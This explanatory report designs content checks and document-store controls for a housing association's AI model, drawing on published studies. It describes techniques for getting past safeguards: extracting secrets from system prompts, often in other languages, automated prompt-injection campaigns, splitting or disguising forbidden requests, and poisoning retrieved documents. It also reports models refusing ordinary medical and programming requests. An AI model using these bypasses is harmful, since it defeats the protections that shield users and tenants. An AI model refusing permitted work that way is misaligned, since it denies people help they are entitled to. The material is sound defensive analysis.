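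**Cloud moderation services** run classifiers on the vendor's machines. Microsoft's *Content filter* describes a service that checks both the prompt and the answer. According to Open Exam Prep's study guide *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service* (2026), it blocks content of medium or high severity by default in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Customers can change the thresholds. This is the quickest option to set up, but the association would have to send tenants' data to another company, and the standard categories don't cover its rules on eviction.

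All of these checks except pattern rules use models that read text an attacker may have written, so an attacker can try to fool the check as well as the assistant. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) advises against relying on a language model alone to judge anything consequential.

### Checking an answer while it streams

Most chat interfaces stream answers, displaying each part as soon as the model produces it. Safety checks then have to run on unfinished text, and OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

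*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to time the check. Its classifier takes 36 milliseconds per call, and the average answer has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences or parts of sentences. If the model produces 40 tokens a second, the options compare as follows.

| When the check runs | When the user first sees text | Delay added by the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the complete answer | After 4 seconds | 36 ms |
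| After each sentence, while the model waits | After 0.3 seconds | 576 ms |
| After each sentence, while the model writes the next one | After 0.3 seconds | 36 ms |

The delays come from a simulation that replayed finished answers, so a busy live service may be slower. The last option is fast because the model needs 250 milliseconds to write the next sentence, by which time the check has finished. If an answer has $N$ sentences of $n$ tokens each, the model writes $v$ tokens a second and a check takes $c$ seconds, the added delay is roughly

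$$c + (N-1)\,\max\!\left(0,\; c - \frac{n}{v}\right).$$

A policy-reading model that took one second per check would add about 12 seconds to a four-second answer, so running it once, on the complete text, is better.

Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. Checking sentence by sentence requires 16 decisions for the average answer, and a single false alarm is enough to stop the answer. Checking every token would require 160 decisions, many of them in the middle of a sentence. Yu and colleagues give their classifier the user's question and everything written so far, not just the latest sentence, which helps when a sentence is harmful only in context.

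Cloud services offer a faster but riskier mode that displays text immediately and checks it in the background. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden text, and the app then has to remove what it has already displayed. A 160-token answer has about 640 characters, so an officer could read all of it before the warning arrived. AWS's background mode also can't mask sensitive information, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

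The size of each piece also affects the cost. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters. At that rate, 10,000 answers a day of 640 characters each would need about 130,000 checks, compared with 10,000 if each answer were checked once.

The housing association should hold back each sentence until it passes the safety check. For draft emails, it can check the whole text at once, because the officer has to read the complete draft before sending it anyway.

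### Setting the threshold

Many content classifiers score text the way an injection detector does, and a lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 10,000 answers a day are harmful and the association is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers blocked | 18 | 14 |
| Harmful answers shown | 2 | 6 |
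| Harmless answers blocked | 200 | 20 |
| Share of blocked answers that were harmful | 8% | 41% |

Let $M$ be the cost of showing a harmful answer and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. The strict setting costs $2M + 200B$ a day and the lenient one costs $6M + 20B$. The strict setting is therefore cheaper when

$$4M > 180B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M > 45B.$$

If an officer needs four minutes to look up the information in a wrongly blocked answer, the strict setting is worthwhile when a harmful answer does more damage than the loss of three hours of work. A rude phrase does far less because the officer can delete it in seconds, but advice that leads to an unlawful eviction could easily do much more. The association should therefore set a separate threshold for each category, lenient for rudeness and strict for eviction.

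The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$ and showing it has an expected cost of $pM$. The software should block it when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+M}.$$

With $M = 45B$, the threshold is $1/46$, or about 2%. It is this low because one harmful answer counts as 45 times as bad as one wrongly blocked answer. A classifier's score is often not a true probability, so the team should check it against labelled answers. If officers judge 2% of the answers that score around 0.3 to be harmful, then 0.3 is the right threshold for the score.

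The best setting also depends on the number of harmful answers. If there were 40 a day instead of 20, and the classifier caught the same share of them, the strict setting would stop eight more harmful answers than the lenient one and still block about 180 more harmless ones. The strict setting would then be worthwhile if $M > 22.5B$.

Neither setting is good enough for an outcome that must never happen. Even the strict one misses one harmful answer in ten.

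### What happens to a flagged answer

Blocking is the simplest response, but the association could also send uncertain cases to a person. The strict setting flags 218 answers a day and the lenient one flags 34. The software could block those 34 and send the other 184, of which four are harmful, to a reviewer. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about six hours a day. Blocking all 184 would take up about 12 hours of officers' time, because they would have to look up the 180 harmless answers themselves. Review takes less time, but it works only if officers can wait for their answers and the reviewer stays alert when 45 out of 46 cases are harmless.

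A policy-reading model could do the first review of those 184 answers. This would take much less compute than running it on all 10,000, although the model might make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

A warning is suitable when the user can judge the answer. For example, the assistant could display advice on eviction beside the relevant rule from the manual, since a trained officer can recognise bad advice. A warning doesn't help if the answer reveals a protected address, because the harm is done once the user reads it.

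The software can also rewrite the answer. Masking a phone number, for example, keeps the rest of a useful reply. Asking the model for a new version is riskier, because each attempt is another chance for a harmful answer to get past the check. If every attempt were harmful and the check had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through in three attempts would be $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. The software should therefore limit the number of attempts and block the answer when it reaches that limit.

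The team also has to decide what the software does when a check can't run, for example because a cloud service is down. The software should hold the answer back if the check was for a category the association has ruled out entirely. If the check was for rudeness, it can show the answer and record that no check took place.

### Fixed rules for secrets and personal data

Secrets such as passwords and access keys should not be in the prompt. If the assistant needs a password to open the tenancy database, ordinary software can hold the password and make the connection, so the model needs to see only the result.

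Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with orders never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code, and succeeded with 296 models. The others are not necessarily safe, because the researchers had not finished testing 50 and had discarded 17. Four newer models brought the total to 300 successful extractions. In 170 of these, the agent used a language other than English, most often French. A simple filter that blocked replies containing the code would have stopped all 300, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the exact code appeared in the reply.

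A filter for leaked secrets compares each answer with a list of known secrets before the user sees it. It should ignore differences in spacing and capital letters. A streamed answer may split a secret between two pieces of text, so for a secret of $n$ characters, the software should hold back up to the last $n-1$ characters until the text that follows rules out a match.

Personal data is harder to handle because the same phone number can be fine in one answer and harmful in another. A rule that blocked every phone number would also block the emergency repairs line, so the association could keep a list of its own public numbers and allow those. For a draft email, the software could look up every phone number, email address and home address in the tenancy database and block the draft if any of them belongs to someone other than the recipient. Some formats have a built-in test that reduces false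 alarms. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the test.

### Testing an output filter against a persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reported more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of a chatbot. Its system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. In each round, an attacking model sent ten messages, scored the replies and used the best attempts to write new ones. A reply scored 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. The attacker and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

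| Configuration | Result in up to 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| No defence | Everything leaked by round 9 |
| Patterns and a model that screen the user's message | Score of 0.9 or more in round 39 |
| Rules such as "never reveal credentials" | Score of 0.9 or more in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's message | Score of 0.9 or more in round 84 |
| Instructions that rank the system prompt above the user | Score of 0.9 or more in round 247 |
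| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Score of 0.9 or more in round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Highest score 0.10 |
| Output filter alone | No leaks |
| All defences together | No leaks |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It checks only the reply, so nothing in the attacker's message can change what it blocks. It only has to detect the secret itself, while a filter on incoming messages would have to cover every way of asking for it.

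Deep and colleagues then ran both configurations that included the filter three more times each, and again nothing leaked. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. Each one did break on its own, but the combination without the output filter did better than the conclusion suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its highest score was 0.10, which is too low for any reply to have contained a complete secret.

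The output filter's perfect result also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers measured leaks with the same kind of text matching that the filter uses. The filter therefore removed what the score was designed to count. A reply that spelled out the token letter by letter could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The attacking model built on its highest-scoring attempts, so the search did not favour such replies either. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that text matching misses encoded and paraphrased leaks. They tested only single messages and did not report how many harmless replies the filter blocked. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

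The filter is still a very good control for a known secret, because a token has one correct form and the team can add the most likely disguises to the list. Other confidential information often has no fixed form. Suppose the tenant who fled a violent partner now lives at 14 Alder Court. The software can block that address, its abbreviations and its postcode, but it can't match a description such as "above the chemist opposite the station". A classifier or a policy-reading model might catch that description but would miss others. To protect her, the association has to keep the address, and any notes that could reveal it, out of the prompt.

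## How much harmful content the checks miss and how much harmless content they block

The housing association example assumed that, at the strict threshold, the classifier blocks 90% of harmful answers and only 2% of harmless ones. No classifier in the table below achieved both rates, even on public test sets, where classifiers tend to score better than they do in real use.

### How the products compare

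Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,445 English prompts, about two-thirds of them harmful. Most prompts came from public collections with existing labels, and annotators labelled 145 new ones. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took labelled examples from 17 public test sets and added harmless text to bring each example to a fixed length. The *LongGuard* figures below are for its shortest texts, about 250 words. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful texts that the classifier caught, then the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

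| Classifier | Young | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 82.0 / 8.8 | Strict setting 87.9 / 15.3, loose setting 56.5 / 3.6 |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 78.0 / 8.2 | 86.4 / 16.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1 / 12.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | – | 83.7 / 18.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 32.2 / 4.1 | 41.5 / 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8 / 2.7 | 66.1 / 7.9 |

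The best products catch around four times as many of Young's harmful prompts as the worst, but they also flag more harmless ones. Llama Guard's two results are so far apart that a buyer can't predict much from either about how it would handle a third kind of text. It may have done so badly on Young's harmful prompts because most of them are jailbreaks.

A team could also use a general-purpose language model as the check. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested both types on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public sets. Half were harmful according to the sets' own labels, and two other models that relabelled a sample of 150 mostly agreed. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini was more balanced, wrongly flagging 10% and missing 19%. The dedicated classifiers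 raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more content of kinds their documentation doesn't cover.

Which harms a classifier covers can matter more than its overall accuracy. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three classifiers judge the same answers to harmful questions. WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the answers on fraud, while ShieldGemma 2B flagged only 0.2%. ShieldGemma flagged more of the answers on chemical weapons, 33% compared with WildGuard's 19%. None of ShieldGemma's four policies covers fraud, so it would offer almost no protection against rental scams, for example.

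Young also found that two classifiers sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of judging it, one of them in 13.6% of its responses. Software that calls a classifier should therefore accept only a valid verdict and treat any other output as a check that failed to run.

### Why public test scores don't carry over

Developers can train a classifier on the public prompts that testers later use, or on very similar ones. In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was already poor on the public prompts.

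The size of Qwen3Guard's drop is questionable because there were only 145 new prompts, and Young designed them to sound like ordinary business or research requests. One example in the paper is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would call harmless. Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about whether a prompt is harmful.

The labels in public datasets are disputed too. Annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models disagreed on 10–20% of the examples in another dataset, BeaverTails. With labels this uncertain, a difference of two or three points between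 products is weak evidence that one is better, and a classifier that matches a public dataset perfectly could still disagree with the association's officers.

A detection threshold that produces few false alarms in testing can produce many more on real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a sample of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless messages from real chatbot users, depending on the language model it protected. At 10,000 harmless messages a day, that is 1,200 to 2,700 false alarms instead of the expected 500.

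Real users write half-sentences, paste in odd material and ask about things missing from curated collections, so detectors can give their harmless messages higher scores. Setting the threshold on real messages brought false alarms back down, but the detectors then missed many more attacks of some kinds. So a vendor's detection rate and false positive rate may both be accurate for its own test data but impossible to achieve together on a customer's data.

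Google's researchers allow for this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They train on traffic from one Google product, test on traffic from another, and add harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The housing association could do something similar with a few thousand of its own past answers. This is harder with some cloud services. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails return a decision without a detailed score. The customer can choose among the available settings but can't set an exact threshold.

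### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what a large investment in content checks can achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that testers attacked for thousands of hours. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models use it to generate examples, on which Anthropic trains one classifier to check incoming messages and another to check answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

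Their paper describes two ways that testers got past the older design. Some split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others had the model disguise its answer so that a classifier that checked only the answer couldn't interpret it. These tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who got through might still receive a poor answer.

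The 2026 system checks each answer together with the question. It first runs a simple probe on activations that the main model has already computed, which saves money. A probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the results of the probe and the larger classifier.

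Testers tried to find a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost of the checks | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
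|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on messages and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check on question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the evidence for better security is weaker because it rests on a count of one flaw. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort. These results all come from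 researchers at Anthropic.

An ordinary firm can't expect similar results from a broad policy. Very few people ask a chatbot about nerve gas, so a classifier can err toward blocking anything on the subject and still refuse only one request in 2,000. The housing association's rules cover eviction, threats, self-harm and other people's data, which its officers deal with all day, so an equally strict classifier would block legitimate requests far more often. If the association rents a closed model, it can't build the probe, because the vendor doesn't share the activations. It also lacks the testers and traffic to tune the thresholds so finely.

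### Professional questions that look dangerous

Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few users can have many harmless requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The July 2026 preprint *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues) reports what may be a severe case of this. It tested Anthropic's Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses of rare diseases. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of MedQA and none of RareBench. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 failed, the other three models all answered the same 215 correctly,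 so most were not hard.

When the RareBench prompt was reworded to remove the clinical role, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the questions it had refused before. Severe inherited disorders in children triggered refusals far more often than autoimmune diseases in adults, for no obvious safety reason. Many refusals were empty replies with a code, which suggests a separate check more than the model itself, but the preprint can't establish which component was responsible.

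Models also refuse harmless requests because of a single word or topic. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes refusals to write a study plan for synthetic biology and to write code that used "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust.

This fault leads one team to complain while the overall figures look fine. If one housing question in 200 is about domestic abuse and the check blocks 40% of those, the total block rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the officer who handles the abuse cases would find the assistant almost useless.

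### Other languages, dialects and identity terms

*Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual classifiers wrongly flagged 16–17% of real prompts from Polish users. The researchers were comparing these classifiers with their own Polish one. Annotators checked only texts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the study can't show how much harmful text all of them missed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the writing system alone can also raise a text's harm score, and describes training data built to prevent this.

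Some models, though, are more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found this in 22 of 61 model configurations after testing their safety in ten languages. The study tested chat models, not content classifiers, but the result is a good reason to test each language rather than assume that errors rise steadily as a language gets rarer.

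If the association's check blocks Polish emails at three times the rate of English ones, classifier error is a more likely cause than a difference in what tenants write. Block rates don't show which harmful emails the check missed. To find those, someone who reads Polish has to review a sample of the emails it allowed.

*Lost in Moderation* (Pohlmann, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that they often treated identity terms such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They also wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and replies that argued against hate. All five missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

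The association's checks could block an email from a tenant who quotes racist abuse in order to report it, yet let through a politely worded message that drives a gay neighbour out. They would also block more messages from tenants whose everyday dialect includes reclaimed slurs than from other tenants. A team can test for such bias by changing only the group named in a sentence, or by rewriting the sentence in a dialect, and checking whether the verdict changes.

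### Long texts and conversations

Chen and colleagues placed the same kinds of harmful examples in longer and longer harmless texts. On average, their 15 classifier configurations caught 73% of the harmful examples in texts of about 250 words and 23% in texts of about 32,000 words. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66% to 15%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell only from 84% to 69%. The classifiers passed harmless texts at about the same rate regardless of length, so a team that tracked only false alarms would not notice that its classifier was missing more harmful content.

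Length was not the main cause. When the researchers filled the long texts with copies of the harmful example, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In ordinary texts, the harmful part gets a smaller share of the classifier's attention as the text gets longer. Checking a long text in pieces therefore helps, but it also causes more false alarms.

Splitting doesn't work when the harm is spread over a conversation and each message looks innocent. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught only 24% of hostile conversations when given all six turns, and 16% when given five. Products differ widely on conversations too. In a test on conversations written by people, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one 99.7% of the time, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 did so only 69.5% of the time, where chance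 is 50%.

This fault is easy to overlook in the logs, because every entry says "passed". A reviewer has to read whole conversations to see it.

### Harmless documents, harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether an assistant that answers from checked documents is safer than the model alone, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

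Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful text in the documents explains only part of the rise. Of the retrieved document sets, 94.7% were safe, and Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. With safe documents, GPT-4o's share of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

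An and colleagues found that some unsafe answers put harmless information to a bad use, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from the model's training, even though the model was instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't fully carry over to summarising sources.

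However, they counted a set of documents as unsafe only if two models both classified it that way, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained part of a harmful answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled for this in September 2026 by choosing the documents themselves. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of the time that the model gave the specific harmful answer the researchers were looking for.

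| Model | No documents | One document contains the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A document that contained the answer made every model much more likely to give it. Documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer had little effect on most models. The measure used in the table could miss harmful answers that differed from the expected one, so three classifiers also judged every response, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two of them called it unsafe. By that measure, documents on the same topic made Qwen clearly more harmful and Phi slightly more harmful, while the other three models stayed near their starting level or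 fell below it.

This partly confirms the 2025 finding. Harmless documents can weaken a model's safety, but whether they do depends on the model. Random documents made all five models safer, so prompt length alone can't explain the weakening. Both studies used fairly simple set-ups without the extra filters of a commercial product, and the replication ran each test only once. Still, a vendor's safety score for a model tested without documents is poor evidence of how safe the same model will be in the housing assistant, so the association should repeat its content tests with real passages in the prompt.

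### The disagreement about over-blocking

People who favour strict defaults point out that the two errors affect different people. An officer whose answer the software wrongly blocks knows about it and can check the manual instead, while a tenant harmed by an answer may never learn that a machine was involved. A firm can also relax a strict setting later, but it can't undo a disclosure.

The opposing argument is that wrongful refusals also do harm, which is easy to ignore because nobody reports an incident when an assistant doesn't answer. For example, a doctor gets no help diagnosing a sick child, or a tenant can't report abuse in her own words. Pohlmann's results suggest that this harm falls heavily on groups that hate speech rules are supposed to protect.

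Comparing Qwen3Guard's two settings gives a rough estimate of how many more harmless answers a strict check blocks for each extra harmful one it stops. Suppose 20 of the association's 10,000 answers a day are harmful and its traffic resembles the short texts used by Chen and colleagues. The strict setting would then stop about six more harmful answers a day than the loose one and block about 1,160 more harmless ones, or about 185 for each extra harmful answer stopped. If each wrongful block takes up four minutes of an officer's time, the strict setting is worthwhile only when an average harmful answer does more damage than 12 hours of lost work. Everyday traffic may well produce fewer false alarms than these test sets, but the ratio would have to improve a great deal before a strict setting made sense for blocking rude answers.

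Some over-blocking comes from judging the prompt instead of the outcome. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 1,535 of 41,944 exchanges (3.7%) were harmful. The two labels disagreed mostly where a malicious-looking prompt received a safe answer. A firm that blocked on the prompt alone would have refused about half of the prompts, most of them needlessly. Anthropic also found that judging the prompt and answer together reduced both refusals and successful attacks.

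Reported rates of over-blocking can also be too high. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals to people who defend computer systems, counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". This method matched human annotators' judgments only 80% of the time and counted more refusals than they did.

Strict defaults are easiest to defend for rare and very serious harms that ordinary work hardly touches, such as weapons. For a landlord's broad policy, the evidence favours a milder setting that checks answers instead of questions, with strict thresholds for the few categories where one mistake could ruin somebody's life. That conclusion depends on estimates of how much damage each error does, because these studies count errors and don't follow what happens to people afterwards. The case for strictness is stronger if wrongly refused officers usually find the right answer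 in a minute, and much weaker if they give up or paste the tenant's email into a public chatbot.

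## Controlling what enters the document store

To keep a protected address out of the prompt, the software needs a record of which passages contain it and who may read them. Somebody has to make this record when the document enters the store. That is also the best time to stop a false document, before the software retrieves it to answer a question.

### An intake procedure

FINOS's *CCC Generative AI Platform Controls*, a draft list from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, requires retrieved data to come from approved sources and to be authorised for its intended purpose. It also requires organisations to clean everything they take in, including material from their own knowledge bases. The housing association could do this in six steps:

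1. A named person approves the source. The head of repairs can approve each edition of the repairs manual, but nobody can approve every email, since 300 a day at two minutes each would take ten hours. The association instead approves the mailbox as a whole, and the software labels its contents as written by outsiders.
2. The software removes hidden text and active content.
3. It splits the document into passages and attaches the owner, date, version and access rights to each one. The labels have to be on the passage because the search step retrieves passages, not whole documents.
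4. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each passage.
5. The owner sets an expiry date. After that date, the search skips the passage until the owner renews it.
6. When the association replaces or deletes the document, the software deletes every passage and search vector made from it.

Hidden text is text that software extracts from a document but a reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A human approver will miss it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) has a separate class for attacks that exploit differences between what people see on a web page and what software extracts from it. To find hidden text, the association can turn each page into an image, run text recognition on it and compare the result with the extracted text. This check may also flag useful material, such as image descriptions for blind readers, and it doesn't detect planted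 instructions that readers can see.

Active content includes macros, scripts and images that load from outside servers. Converting a document to plain text removes this content, but can also scramble the columns of a rent schedule.

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns any text into 64 characters. Changing a repair deadline from 7 days to 8 produces a completely different hash. If the software recalculates the hash at retrieval and it doesn't match the one stored at intake, the text has changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the text is true. An attacker who can rewrite both the passage and its stored hash will escape detection, so the hashes should be kept in a separate database with different permissions. Logs can use the same hashes and version numbers to identify what the model read.

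Updating a document by replacing its passages one by one can leave old advice behind. If the old version of a manual had 12 passages and the new one has 10, two old passages may remain searchable. The software should delete everything with the old document's identifier, along with any saved answers based on that document. A tester can then search for an unusual phrase from the old document to check that nothing is left. Expiry dates remove documents that nobody remembered to delete, but they can also remove a correct safety procedure if its owner forgets to renew it, so the owner needs a reminder well before the date.

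### Why access rights must apply at retrieval

*Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications* (Huang, 2023) recommends controlling which information each user can retrieve, so that marketing staff, for example, can't retrieve research documents. It also recommends controls on the finished answer. These are useful as a second check, but they can't replace the controls on retrieval.

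Suppose a junior officer asks the housing assistant to summarise recent safety concerns at Alder Court. The search retrieves a restricted note about a tenant who fled a violent partner. The model writes: "One resident recently moved in after leaving a violent partner, and staff should not confirm her presence to callers." A check after generation finds no name, flat number or phone number for her. But only one household moved into the building that month, so the officer now knows who she is and where she lives.

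The software could instead block every answer whose prompt included a restricted passage, but the officer would lose the harmless parts of the summary, and the refusal would reveal that confidential information about Alder Court exists. If the search excludes the note from the start, the model can't summarise it, hint at it or repeat it in response to a planted instruction.

The software should apply access rights during the search, not after it has chosen the five closest passages. Suppose the association has 2,000 homes and an officer may open the records of 40, or 2%. If the search ignores access rights, and each of the five passages it picks has an independent 2% chance of being one the officer may read, the chance that none is allowed is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. Filtering afterwards would usually leave the officer with no passages, even when relevant ones were available.

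Access rights also change after a document is added, so it is safer to label a passage "Alder Court team" than to list the team's members. The software can then look up the current members whenever somebody asks a question. Saved answers need the same protection, or an answer prepared for a manager could later be shown to a junior officer.

### False documents that contain no instructions

A false repair deadline can mislead the model without telling it to do anything, so an injection detector will often miss it.

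*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that five false texts per question, planted in a store of millions, were enough to make the system give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents a single false document as an update to existing knowledge. This is a problem for any organisation whose policies change, because its genuine updates look much the same.

A large store gives little protection by itself, since the search step picks only the few passages closest to the question. The number of correct passages competing for those places matters more. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a store of texts. It succeeded 62% of the time with the original store, 11% after they added more correct texts and 3% after they added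 many more. Another attack, designed to make each planted text as effective as possible, still succeeded 20% of the time with the largest store. The housing manual probably states each deadline only once, so it resembles the original store more than the enlarged ones.

Splitting documents and re-ranking the results can also disrupt an attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li et al., 2026) found that these two ordinary steps cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88% to 13% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. However, a version of the attack adapted to both steps succeeded 92% of the time. Adding TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious groups of similar passages and resolves conflicts among the rest, lowered this only to 69%. The attacker had models similar to those in the target system, which is realistic if the target uses public search models.

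Many tests of filters for false documents used planted texts that were unusually easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations and found that in at least eight the planted texts contained the exact question under attack. When they removed the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, the search still retrieved 93% of them. The share missed by RAGuard, a filter they rebuilt from its published description, rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate for the setting they used, so a buyer couldn't tell how many genuine documents the filter would remove.

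Layered defences have a similar weakness. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that three layers cut the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1% in a store of 2.68 million passages. The defence was weaker against adaptive attacks, because the same planted text could mislead both the re-ranking step and the check for agreement among passages.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits the influence of any one passage. In a normal system, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can change how it uses the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

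One version extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. In the researchers' settings for short questions, if all ten passages give an answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two of those answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again, so a false deadline that appears in only one passage is left out.

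With the small model Mistral-7B and questions about recent news, this version answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues also proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. Unlike a measured attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried, but it doesn't cover the other 62% of questions or attacks on more than one passage.

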